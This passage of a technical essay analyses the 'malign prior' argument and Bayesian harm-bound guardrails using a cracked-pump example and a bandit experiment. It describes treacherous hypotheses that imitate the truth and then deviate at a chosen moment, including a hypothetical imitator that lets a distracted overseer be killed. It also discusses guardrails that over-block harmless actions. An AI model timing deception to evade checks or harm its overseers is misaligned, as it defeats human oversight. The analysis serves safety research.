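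His ranges were wide, however, at 18 to 150 bits for guessing the output rule and 18 to 100 for the direct program. Christiano answered that a program that searches for important predictions probably has a simpler variant that searches for patterns agents could make on purpose, such as the most common sequence. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and his preliminary estimate put the two kinds of search within 8 to 15 bits of each other, a factor of about 250 to 33,000. Neither wrote out the programs, and the estimates moved by dozens of bits in one conversation. Because each bit changes the odds by a factor of two, these estimates cannot settle them.

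### Should we believe it too?

Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the malign hypothesis were the simplest explanation of the data, we ought to believe it about our own world. Cole Wyeth, a critic of Christiano's argument, used to reason similarly that a predictor is not under attack if it has good reasons to take simulations seriously. He partly changed his mind after discussions at a conference, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025).

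He was persuaded because the universal prior includes no expectation that the predictor is running on a computer. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and that somebody probably built the predictor. Under the universal prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so data from a robot's camera are surprising. A universe whose inhabitants imitate only decision makers explains such data with little added complexity. This hypothesis gains extra weight only because the prior omits what we know about the predictor's origin, so people who have that knowledge have no reason to give it the same weight.

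Wyeth quotes a stronger version from Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. In this version, the agents' universe has the same laws as ours, and they run a trillion simulations of our planet. Each simulation takes about as many bits to describe as the real planet, so together they should outweigh it. Wyeth denies that a trillion copies carry a trillion times the weight of one. Copies in less convenient places take more bits to describe, and the combined weight of all the copies, however many there are, cannot exceed that of the universe that contains them.

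Wyeth still lists many conditions that must hold for the argument to work. The agents' universe must be simple, have a great deal of spare computing power, and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment takes many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and may have to coordinate with rivals attempting the same thing. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, though he no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed. His view seems fair given the evidence so far.

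### Counting simulations instead of bits

Matolcsi thinks that the universal prior is a distraction. His oracle, which advises surrender to the aliens, concludes that it is in a simulation by counting simulations, without comparing program lengths. Program length becomes necessary only if the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real and simulated oracles, and counting them no longer gives a ratio. With the universal prior, the simulators need only one simulation, as long as its location is easy to describe.

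This version answers the complaint that no practical predictor can run the agents' universe, because the oracle never runs it. The oracle reasons in general terms about who would build simulations and what they would want, as people do. It is unclear whether such reasoning could yield definite predictions. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that a simulation is compatible with any observations, so being in one reveals nothing about the simulators' values. Wyeth answered that civilisations of this kind might have enough in common to push in the same direction.

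Xu also considers whether simulators with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with description length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision, and that a hundred equal rivals could agree to each act with a probability of 1%. These replies show that simulators could have a consistent influence, but not that they are likely to.

Matolcsi traces the oracle's bad advice to two causes. First, the oracle and the humans have different evidence about their situation. A farmer whose land goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an oracle. The oracle replies that, as far as it can tell, he exists only as the one sentence it has heard from him. Second, and more important in Matolcsi's view, the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision about war matters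 far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute and is about to end, so the real case should dominate the choice even if it is improbable. Matolcsi thinks it quite likely that he is in a simulation himself, but he makes decisions as though he were not. A guardrail that compares a probability of harm with a fixed threshold does not account for how much more the decision matters in the real case.

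### Faithful until it matters

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to deception need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because the program only specifies a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide to be accurate first and deceptive later. Specifying a civilisation that makes this decision can still take extra bits, since not every civilisation would make it. Cohen's 5 bits amount to a guess that one in 32 of the civilisations that try to control their output would do so in order to deviate, while the rest would be trying to keep their world running.

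A more serious objection appeared in a comment on Xu's essay, written for a review of 2020 posts on the forum LessWrong. Given enough data, a predictor that uses the universal prior does as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate. Agents who keep making false predictions must therefore lose influence, and the remedy is to train the predictor on plenty of data before asking it anything important. According to the comment, though, the guarantee can fail if the world contains the predictor and reacts to its answers.

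The guarantee behind this objection is a standard one. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, states it for any countable list of theories that includes the true one. Let Q(z | D_t) be the probability that the posterior average gives to the next observation z after data D_t. Then

Σ_t E[ Σ_z (P_{i*}(z | D_t) − Q(z | D_t))² ] ≤ ln(1/P(i*)).

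The left-hand side is the expected total squared error over all time if the true theory generates the data. Because the true theory is one of the theories in the average, the average assigns every possible sequence at least P(i*) times the probability that the true theory assigns it. The logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's probability to the average's is therefore at most ln(1/P(i*)). The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of one term per observation, and each term is at least as large as the expected squared error at that step.

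If the true theory has a prior of 2^−100, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). By Hutter's rule for converting the total into a number of mistakes, the predictor should be wrong by more than 0.5 about the probability of an observation at most 277 times, on average, however long it runs. That is very few such errors for a predictor that may make billions of predictions.

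However, the theorem limits the amount of error regardless of how much harm each error does, so one of those 277 occasions could be the decision to build a dangerous machine. The theorem also doesn't specify when the errors occur. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies the error that remains after a given stretch of data. Estimating it from the number of further bits needed to describe the true distribution once the data are known requires correction terms, because the total error is limited only in expectation, and the remaining error is small for most sequences of data but not for all.

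The toy odds of a million to one illustrate what agents could do within the limit. Suppose an outcome occurs to which the true theory gave a probability of 99% and the malign hypothesis gave 1%. Bayes' rule divides the odds by 99, which leaves them at about 10,600 to one. After three such lies, the two hypotheses are roughly level. A 20-bit advantage therefore lets the agents tell about three confident lies that observation exposes before the malign hypothesis loses its lead, and they can delay those lies indefinitely. Lies that no observation ever tests don't reduce the odds.

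The replies to the objection depended on this point. One was that malign behaviour requires only that the predictor gets no feedback on some important decisions and that agents can recognise those decisions. The problem would go away if there were feedback on every important decision and time to recover from a mistake. Commenters on Wyeth's post had the same dispute. One defended a version of the universal prior that restricts the length and running time of programs, since the error limit also applies to it. Another replied that deceptive agents also stay well within the error limit, because they can choose when to make their few false predictions or make them about actions that nobody is likely to take.

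The limit also assumes that the predictor computes the posterior average exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what happens if it only comes close. Let η be the gap, in bits, between the approximate predictor's expected total score and the best possible one. The limit on total squared error then becomes roughly

1.1 × (log₂(1/P(i*)) + η/P(i*)).

If the gap is a millionth of a bit, the extra term is about 1 for a prior of 2^−20. For a prior of 2^−100 it is about 10^24, and the limit is useless. Li and Teng prove that the extra term is unavoidable in the worst case. Their construction replaces the predictions with coin tosses after an opening stretch of data that is very improbable under the average but certain in one particular environment. The overall score barely changes because the opening is rare, but the predictor makes a long run of errors in that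 environment.

The extra error is only of order η when averaged over all environments, weighted by the prior. So a guardrail could score almost perfectly in training and still be badly wrong in the rare circumstances where its answer matters most. Li and Teng show that such a predictor exists, but not that training would produce one.

### How large are the prior odds?

Nobody has calculated these weights. The estimates add up guesses about programs that no one has written, and they disagree even about whether simulation hypotheses outweigh the true theory. If Xu's savings are real and nothing offsets them, simulation hypotheses could start with a billion or a trillion times the true theory's weight. If Cohen's first estimates are right, malign hypotheses have negligible weight compared with harmless programs that make the same predictions. In the discussion of the 2020 review comment, one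 participant suggested that a cautious predictor could cope if the true theory was at most about 30 bits longer than its malign rivals, but nobody has shown that the gap is that small. A 30-bit gap corresponds to odds of a billion to one.

More ordinary data cannot settle the question, because the odds do not change while the imitation is exact. They first change when the agents deviate and an observation reveals the deviation, and according to Christiano's argument, the agents choose when to deviate.

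## What can a hostile hypothesis do to each form of the bound?

Nobody knows the real prior odds, but we can assume bad ones and work out what each guardrail would do. Suppose an AI agent proposes running the pump at full pressure, and only two theories still fit the data. The true theory, T, describes a real, cracked pump and gives a 90% chance of a burst. The simulation hypothesis, S, describes agents who have imitated the pump perfectly so far and want somebody to run it. S gives a 0.1% chance of a burst. T has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and S has a prior of 10⁻², so the prior odds are 10,000 to one in favour of S. The guardrail's threshold C is 5%, and the failure probability δ is 1%.

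Because the imitation has been exact, those odds have not changed, and the posteriors are about 0.0001 for T and 0.9999 for S. T's weight has grown a hundredfold only because the refuted theories had 99% of the prior, which is now divided between T and S.

No published work seems to apply the harm bounds to a simulation hypothesis, so the calculation that follows is new. Critics of the guardrail have mostly raised other problems. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on the harm bound itself, is about whether the list of theories includes the true one. In *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI*, an online discussion of the 2024 blog post, one commenter worried that a Bayesian network might be suitably cautious in training and fail catastrophically later. That failure would come from the network, whereas S causes trouble even if the posterior is exact. The closest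 match is a 2021 example about imitation learning, discussed below.

### Four guardrails and one dangerous action

The posterior average is 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.0011, which is far below the 5% threshold, so the guardrail approves an action that carries 18 times the permitted risk. It would do so even with much less weight on S, because with these harm estimates the average drops below the threshold once the odds in favour of S pass about 17 to one. A simulation hypothesis only five bits shorter than the true theory would start with odds of 32 to one.

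The guardrail for independent data uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm estimate. The products are 0.00009 for T and about 0.001 for S, so the guardrail reports S's estimate of 0.1% and approves the action too. A much lower estimate from S would block the action. If S's estimate were one in 100,000, its product would be about 0.00001, which is smaller than T's, and the guardrail would report T's estimate of 90%. For the action to go ahead, S's estimate has to lie between 0.00009 and 0.05. That range is wide, but it narrows as the odds of S against T fall, and it closes at 18 to one.

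The weak bound divides the largest product by δ · P(i*), which is 10⁻⁸ here, and gives about 100,000. This is a correct upper limit, but it tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A guardrail that compared it with C would stop the pump, but it would also stop nearly everything else. To pass, an action would need a harm estimate below about five in ten billion from S and below about five in a million from T.

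For the main bound, the outcome depends on the cutoff α. With α = 10⁻³, T needs a posterior of at least 0.001 to enter the plausible set, but it has only 0.0001. The set contains only S, whose estimate is 0.1%, so the guardrail approves the action. With α just below 10⁻⁸, T is in the set and the highest estimate is 90%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

| Guardrail | Estimate for the pump | Decision |
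|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0011 | Approves |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | 0.001 | Approves |
| Weak bound | About 100,000 | Blocks, as it would almost any action |
| Plausible set, α = 10⁻³ | 0.001 | Approves |
| Plausible set, α just below 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 | Blocks |

None of the three approvals contradicts a theorem. Bengio and colleagues never proved that the posterior average is a bound. The result for independent data does not cover a theory whose predictions change on a chosen day. The main bound requires α to be smaller than δ · P(i*), so a developer who sets α at 10⁻³ and δ at 1% is assuming that the true theory has a prior above 0.1. In this example, its prior is 100,000 times smaller than that.

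Here, any cutoff below about 10⁻⁴ would have admitted T. The theorem requires a much lower cutoff because it must also hold for unlucky data and because it starts from T's prior, before the data have ruled out the other theories.

### More hostile weight cannot lower the maximum

If T is in the plausible set, the guardrail's bound is at least 0.9, whether S has a posterior of 0.9999 or 0.9999999. Adding a thousand more simulation hypotheses that assign zero risk doesn't change this. Other hypotheses can only raise the maximum, so they can defeat this guardrail only by keeping T out of the set.

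The definition of the set determines how much weight a hostile hypothesis needs to exclude T. T stays in as long as the combined posterior of all the theories likelier than T is at most 1/α − 1 times T's own, where α is the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10⁻³, T stays in at odds of up to 999 to one against it, so S, at 10,000 to one, excludes it. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, the limit is about 100 million to one. Each halving of the cutoff protects against malign hypotheses whose programs are one bit shorter.

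Only theories likelier than T count in this test. If S is replaced with ten million simulation hypotheses that each have a prior of 10⁻⁹, their combined weight is the same, so the posterior average is still 0.0011 and the guardrail based on it still approves the action. But T is now the likeliest single theory, so it belongs to the plausible set at any cutoff, even α = 1, and the guardrail based on the main bound blocks the action. Many individually unlikely hypotheses can therefore dominate the average without affecting the main bound. Hostile hypotheses can push T out of the plausible set only if enough weight is on ones that are each likelier than T.

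The agents in S could try to use the data to raise S's posterior relative to T's, for instance by having S assign a high probability to an outcome that is unlikely under T, in the hope that it occurs. The supermartingale argument limits their chance of success. The inverse of T's posterior is now about 10⁴, and T stays above a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ until that inverse reaches 10⁸. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most 10⁴/10⁸, or one in 10,000. An outcome with that probability would almost never occur, and if S had given it probability 1, S would be refuted when it didn't.

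The remaining problem is the prior. If malign hypotheses together have H times the truth's prior, then P(i*) is at most 1/(1 + H), and the theorem needs a cutoff below δ/(1 + H). In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. With δ at 1%, the cutoff would then have to be below 10⁻³². Cohen's best guess in the same exchange was that the true model is simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also compute when to depart from it. Christiano did not accept this, since a program that contains another program can still have the shorter description.

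The theorem holds in either case, but the hostile weight can make the developers' guess at P(i*) wrong, and their choice of α depends on that guess. If the guess is too high, the guardrail can approve a dangerous action even though all its calculations are correct, and nothing in the data reveals the error. In the example, the guardrail with α = 10⁻³ appears to be working perfectly. Its only theory has predicted every observation so far and implies that the pump is safe.

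A commenter on Cohen's post had worked through a very similar failure. In this example, a program learning to imitate a human demonstrator has ten billion candidate models of that person, all with the same prior. One model is correct. Each of the others is an agent with its own goal, and it predicts exactly what the demonstrator would do because it knows that the demonstrator keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves. These agents all wait for the same moment, when the demonstrator is distracted and the machine could kill the demonstrator with a single action.

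Until then, all the models have equal posteriors. A cutoff of 10⁻⁴ admits 10,000 of them, since the 10,000th has exactly that fraction of the running total. If ties are broken at random, the correct model has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. Without it, the 10,000 models agree at the critical moment, so the program doesn't ask for help and the demonstrator dies. The models then disagree about what to do next, and the program asks for help, but the demonstrator is already dead. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹, all ten billion models are in the set. The correct one disagrees with the others at the critical moment, so the program asks for help before acting.

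Cohen accepted the example as reasonable, but replied that a small enough α makes the probability that the correct model always stays in the set as high as one wants. The program may go a long time without asking a question, but it will ask one when the first model turns treacherous, because the resulting disagreement between models triggers it. The commenter had expected to refute the method but came to agree that it works for low cutoffs. He was less satisfied with higher cutoffs, which are safe only if the prior favours the correct model, and he did not yet see how to design such a prior.

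Bengio and colleagues have some experimental evidence of what happens when the cutoff is too high, from a setting with no malign hypotheses. They simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options and earns a reward each time. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion, which ends the run. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories, all with the same prior. With the cutoff α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often caused an explosion.

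They also checked how often the highest estimate in the plausible set was at or above the true probability of harm. This happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, even for high cutoffs, but the successes came from the less dangerous options. For options with a true harm probability of 50%, a high cutoff usually gave an estimate that was too low. The experiment probably understates the problem, because no theory in it began with a head start over the truth, let alone one of 10,000 to one.

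### How many attackers can there be?

At most 1/P(i*) theories can have a prior at least as large as the true theory's, since otherwise the priors would add up to more than one. In the example, the limit is a million theories, including T. The same reasoning applies to posteriors. T's posterior is currently 0.0001, so at most 10,000 theories, including T, can have a posterior at least that large. If T's posterior fell to its floor of 10⁻⁸, the limit would be 100 million.

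These counts matter most for a predictor that follows one theory at a time. Suppose that a million theories have equal priors, one is true, and each of the others makes one false prediction on a different day. A predictor that always follows the likeliest theory could be wrong about a million times, because each false theory might be in the lead on the day it fails. Cohen noted in the 2021 discussion that the worst-case number of errors for this kind of predictor grows with 1/P(i*), while the error limit for one that averages all its theories grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(i*), which is about 14 in this example.

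Cohen thought the bad case was unrealistic for the early observations, because most theories are simply wrong. He guessed that at least half of the theories with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict even the next paragraph of text. If every observation removed half of these heavier rivals, twenty observations would eliminate a million of them. The remaining rivals would be treacherous models, which can predict as well as the truth but err on purpose. From then on, Cohen expected the truth's posterior to be roughly its prior divided by the prior of the treacherous models. T's posterior, for example, settles at 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or 0.0001.

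Christiano doubted that the number of such models would be small. He argued that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models simpler than the intended one, because one can pad the short program with useless bits. This is true, but it doesn't help the agents in S much, because padding spreads the hypothesis's weight over many versions without adding to it. If we split S into 10,000 equal versions, the posterior average stays the same, and T still needs a cutoff of about 10⁻⁴ if it comes last among the ties. The guardrail for independent data gets safer. Each version now has a product of about 10⁻⁷, while T has 0.00009, so the guardrail reports 90%.

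Hostile hypotheses also have to deviate at the same time. Suppose S's prior is divided among 1,000 hypotheses that each deviate on a different day, so that each has a prior of 10⁻⁵, still ten times T's. On any given day, one of them gives the pump a 0.1% chance of bursting, while the other 999 still match the truth and give 90%. The posterior average is then about 0.9, so the action is blocked. The plausible set with α = 10⁻³ also blocks it, even though T is not in the set, because the set includes the hypotheses that deviate on other days. A guardrail that takes the maximum allows an action only if every theory in the set gives a low estimate for that action on the same day.

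Cohen argued that treacherous models have little reason to cooperate, since each gets only one chance and a world run by another model is probably worth little to it. But he also expected many of them to choose the same moments to act, because some decisions matter much more than others. The models in the hammer example want quite different things and never coordinate, yet removing the overseer is useful to nearly all of them. If many simulators would benefit from the same dangerous action, their hypotheses could agree on it without any arrangement, so it seems unwise to rely on them to disagree.

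### When do the data expose the simulation?

Until S deviates, the odds stay at 10,000 to one, however much data arrive. Bengio and colleagues describe a pair of theories that behave the same way. In one, the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it equals 1 when somebody has recorded that harm occurred. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. They warn that we should not expect the correct theory to win out naturally, even if nobody makes a mistake.

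Suppose the guardrail approves the action and the pump bursts. The burst had probability 0.9 under T and 0.001 under S, so the odds in favour of S fall by a factor of 900, to about 11 to one, and T's posterior rises to about 8%. If someone proposed the same action again, the posterior average would be about 7.5%, above the threshold, so the guardrail would refuse it. A single burst therefore corrects the guardrail, which was supposed to prevent it.

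If the pump survives, which has a 10% chance, the posterior shifts further toward the wrong hypothesis, S. S gave survival a probability of 0.999 and T gave it 0.1, so the lucky outcome counts as evidence that the action was safe, and the odds in favor of S rise to about 100,000 to one.

Other observations could be more decisive. Suppose the sensors record a vibration pattern that had a probability of nearly 1 under T and 10⁻⁶ under S. The odds of S over T fall from 10⁴ to 10⁻², and T's posterior rises from 0.0001 to 0.99. If the vibration starts ten minutes before the burst, there is time to reassess the action and stop the pump, but if they start together, the correction comes too late. Agents who wanted the burst would therefore have good reason to imitate everything up to it, including the vibration.

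In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth argued that a predictor starts learning as soon as the simulation hypothesis and the ordinary one make different predictions, for instance when a promised reward fails to arrive. A commenter answered that by then the predictor may already have done something irreversible, such as handing over power in return for the reward. Both are right, but the second point is what matters for a guardrail. If harms are small and repeated, such as a leaking pump, the data will refute S after a few of them and even the posterior average will recover, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to benefit from the correction.

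Independent data would prevent this kind of timing. In that setting a theory is a single distribution that applies to every observation, so it cannot match T for 5,000 days and then change. It could only deviate at random. Suppose a version of S assigns a one-in-a-million chance each day to the sensors showing something that T rules out. Each day without such a reading counts very slightly against S, multiplying its odds relative to T by 0.999999. After about 2.4 million days the odds are down to 900 to one, T's product overtakes that of S, and the guardrail for independent data starts to report 90%.

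That is about 6,600 years of daily records, and a real guardrail would have to make many decisions before then. Hypotheses whose predictions change only on a chosen day belong to the general setting, where the main bound covers them from the start if the cutoff is low enough.

A guardrail that blocks the action has a different problem, because it also prevents the observations that could contradict S. With α just below 10⁻⁸, nobody runs the pump at full pressure. After twenty years of correct refusals, T's posterior is therefore still 0.0001, and the pump is still safe according to the posterior average. The refusals protect people, but they depend on a theory with very low probability, so they will look like excessive caution to anyone who trusts the leading theory.

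Cohen argued that if the cutoff α is low enough to keep the true theory in the set, the agents in a malign hypothesis gain nothing by waiting, because any deviation triggers a check as long as the cutoff stays unchanged. He thought their only hope was that the operators would tire of the interruptions and quietly raise α. For the pump, any cutoff above about 10⁻⁴ would exclude the true theory.

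## What does a low enough cutoff cost?

For the pump, a cutoff α just below 10⁻⁸ was low enough to keep the true theory in the plausible set. The developer of a real guardrail doesn't know the true theory's prior, so the safe course is to assume it is very low and set α to, say, 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³². The theorem allows this because lowering α can only add theories to the set. But each added theory can block actions, and someone has to find it and work out what it predicts.

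### False alarms

Suppose the AI agent now proposes draining the pump for an inspection. Under both the true theory T and the simulation hypothesis S, the chance of harm is 0.01%. A third theory, A, fits the data as well as T and S do, but under A, draining the pump is certain to cause harm. A has a posterior of 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of T's, so the posterior average stays at about 0.01%. But with α just below 10⁻⁸, the plausible set includes A, so the highest estimate is 100% and the guardrail blocks the inspection.

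More data may not help, because only a harmless inspection would refute A and the guardrail prevents inspections. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. They point out that some simple theories might treat harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset.

The cutoff α does at least limit how many theories can block an action. In a plausible set of N theories, the least likely holds at most 1/N of the set's combined posterior, and it needs at least a fraction α of that total to be included. N is therefore at most 1/α, which is 1,000 for a cutoff of 10⁻³ and 100 million for a cutoff of 10⁻⁸. Any one of those theories can block an action alone.

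Under a prior that favours short programs, such theories are easy to construct. One can amend a program that fits the data so that it behaves differently once some event happens for the first time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this construction in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to show that a Bayesian imitation of trusted humans cannot rule out simple behaviours in new situations, even if the humans would never choose them. The original and amended programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so earlier data cannot separate them, and each bit the amendment adds only halves the program's weight.

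One could amend S in the same way, so that draining the pump floods the building. With α at 10⁻⁸, the amended version belongs to the plausible set if the amendment takes at most 26 bits. With α at 10⁻³², the amendment can take up to 106 bits, or about 13 characters of ordinary text. A simulation hypothesis with high posterior weight therefore causes two problems, because the developer has to lower the cutoff and amended versions of the hypothesis then fill the plausible set.

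Cohen and colleagues also prove that simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly. As experience accumulates, the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. If an engineer drains the pump and nothing happens, A is refuted at once. A theory that gives the inspection a 6% chance of harm, still above the 5% threshold, is harder to rule out. Each uneventful inspection multiplies its weight relative to T by about 0.94, so it takes 38 inspections to reduce that weight from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁸, and 75 to reduce it to below 10⁻⁹. The mentor also has to know which warnings to ignore, because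 an engineer who ran the pump at full pressure to show that doing so was harmless would probably burst it.

The suggestion comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent plans for the worst case among its most probable models of the world. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more reward the mentor might gain compared with the agent. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. However, they choose the models differently, adding them from most to least probable until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. In the pump example, S alone covers 99.99%, so a 95% set would contain only S, and planning for the worst case would mean trusting S.

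### Could hostile theories steer the system by blocking?

The agents in a malign hypothesis could raise false alarms on purpose. Suppose there are two ways to empty a tank, with true risks of 0.1% and 4.9%. A malign hypothesis in the plausible set gives a high risk estimate for the safer method and a low one for the riskier method. The guardrail then blocks the safer method and approves the riskier one, since no hypothesis in the set puts the riskier method's risk above 5%.

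While the theorem's conditions hold, hostile theories can steer the choice of action only by removing options from the permitted list. T is in the set, so any action with a true risk above 5% fails the check no matter what the other theories predict.

Hostile theories can still leave the system with the worst of the permitted actions. If the system empties the tank 25 times, the chance of at least one accident is about 2.5% with the safer method and 72% with the other. The developers therefore need a cutoff they would accept for every action, because hostile theories could push the risk close to it each time.

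Blocking everything is harmless only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the pressure is rising, there is a 20% chance of a flood unless somebody opens a relief valve, and a theory like A predicts disaster if anybody opens it. The guardrail blocks the valve from being opened, and the harm bound still holds because it covers opening the valve, not leaving it closed. If the developers treat waiting as an action too, every option may exceed the threshold, and the theorem doesn't specify what to do then.

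Christiano raised the same worry on a larger scale in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If many cautious systems run important parts of the world, they might all stop at the same time. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, replied that one could start with a single AI project to research how to organise the world. That would limit how much stops at once, but someone would still have to make sure the project could pause safely.

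### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious in the simulation with exploding rewards. The simulation is a bandit, a standard test problem, with ten options called "arms". Each arm has a random string of ten bits, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its string and the hidden string both have a 1. Each reward the agent receives is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

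The researchers set the explosion level at the average reward expected of the best arm, about 4.1. An arm with exactly that average has an even chance of exploding each time it is pulled. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

A game lasts at most 25 steps. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden strings, updates the weights after every reward, and picks arms at random, favoring those it expects to give high rewards. Before each pick, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds the threshold C. If it removes all ten, the game ends. For each of several thresholds, the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games. For comparison, they included a "cheating" guardrail that knows the hidden string.

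| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut games short |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low |
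| Largest product of posterior and harm | Few | Low |

The explosions with the cheating guardrail come from the threshold. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion, even if its risk estimates are perfect.

A low cutoff loses so much reward because it often ends the game at the first step. At that point all 1,024 theories have the same posterior, and any α low enough for the theorem admits all of them. One of these theories is that the hidden string consists of ten ones, which would make an arm's average reward equal to the number of ones in its string. Under this theory, a typical arm with five ones has an 81% chance of an explosion, compared with 14% averaged over all theories. With a threshold of 10%, only arms with at most two ones pass. In about 57% of games none of the ten arms passes, so the game ends before the agent picks anything. With the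 posterior average, arms with up to four ones pass, and fewer than 1% of games end at the first step.

The guardrail based on the largest product begins in the same position if all posteriors start out equal. The theory with the largest product is then the one with the highest harm estimate, so this guardrail is as cautious as one with a very low α. It approved the dangerous pump only because S started out so much more probable than T.

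With a moderate α, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. On these results alone, a developer might as well use the average, which is simpler. But the experiment included no hostile theories, so it measured the drawbacks of a low cutoff in a setting where the cutoff had little to protect against.

The underestimates for dangerous arms at high cutoffs came from a separate test in which the agent picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions to end the game. The theorem guarantees that the highest estimate in the plausible set is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, where α is the cutoff. This bound is about 90% at a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ and guarantees nothing at cutoffs above about 0.001.

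### Finding the unlikely theories

In the bandit, a computer can check all 1,024 theories. A realistic guardrail would have to search for the theories in its plausible set, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be much harder than estimating the posterior.

This is because an omission can change a maximum much more than an average. If a program overlooks T when it assesses the pump at full pressure, the posterior average falls by less than 0.0001, but the highest estimate in the plausible set falls from 90% to 0.1%, and the guardrail approves the action.

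Unlikely theories are also the easiest to overlook. A program that draws theories at random in proportion to their posteriors needs about 10,000 draws, on average, to draw T. It would need 100 million if T's posterior fell to its floor of 10⁻⁸, and about 10³⁰ if the malign hypotheses outweighed the truth by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. At a billion draws a second, that last search would take about 40 trillion years.

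A sensible program would look for cautious theories directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose theories and sampling from it at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring theories. They would also like to derive bounds that need only part of a theory, because a complete account of the data is too large to search through while an agent waits. People do something similar when they imagine what could go wrong with a plan.

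Directed search helps more with blocking than with approving. The program can block an action once it finds one plausible theory with a harm estimate above the threshold, but to approve the action it has to establish that no such theory exists, which a failed search doesn't do. If the program approved actions after a failed search, the guarantee would depend on how often the search misses such a theory, and no one has a bound on that.

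Christiano and Kosoy disagreed about whether a low enough cutoff would require too much computation. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, as a trained neural network arguably does. Running all the plausible ones would multiply the computation by the ratio of malign weight to true weight. Kosoy thought that an efficient algorithm could probably consider several hypotheses, since the agents in a malign hypothesis already have to consider both their own world and the one they imitate. The developers also don't need to find every plausible theory, as long as they don't miss the true one.

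Kosoy suggested some ways to do this with neural networks. One was to train many networks from different random starting points. Another was to train, for each prediction, a rival network that makes the opposite prediction, and to compare how hard the two were to train. If the rival was nearly as easy to train, that would suggest the prediction was not settled. Kosoy described these ideas as nowhere near a solution, and Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to write down such an algorithm.

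### Asking for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which introduced the plausible set, Cohen and colleagues describe a program that imitates a human demonstrator. When the plausible models of the demonstrator disagree, the program sometimes asks her to choose, which is a milder response than refusing to act. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and asks her with whatever probability is left. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that she opens a valve and a 10% chance that she leaves it shut, and a second model gives 60% and 40%. The program opens the valve with probability 0.6, leaves it shut with probability 0.1, and asks her with probability 0.3. If the models agree, the lowest probabilities add up to 1 and the program acts without asking.

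A false alarm therefore costs a question, and the answer counts as evidence against the models that were wrong. The main theorem limits how much the program asks. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and P(i*) the prior of the true model of the demonstrator. Then

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/P(i*) + 12).

Since the sum of the cubes is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, although the total number of questions may still be infinite. Dividing α by ten multiplies the limit on the sum by a thousand. Because α has to be below P(i*), a smaller prior can require a smaller α, and halving both multiplies the limit by about sixteen. A further theorem shows that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but its bound contains the same α⁻³ and so also loosens as α falls. Cohen and colleagues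 call the dependence on the prior a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

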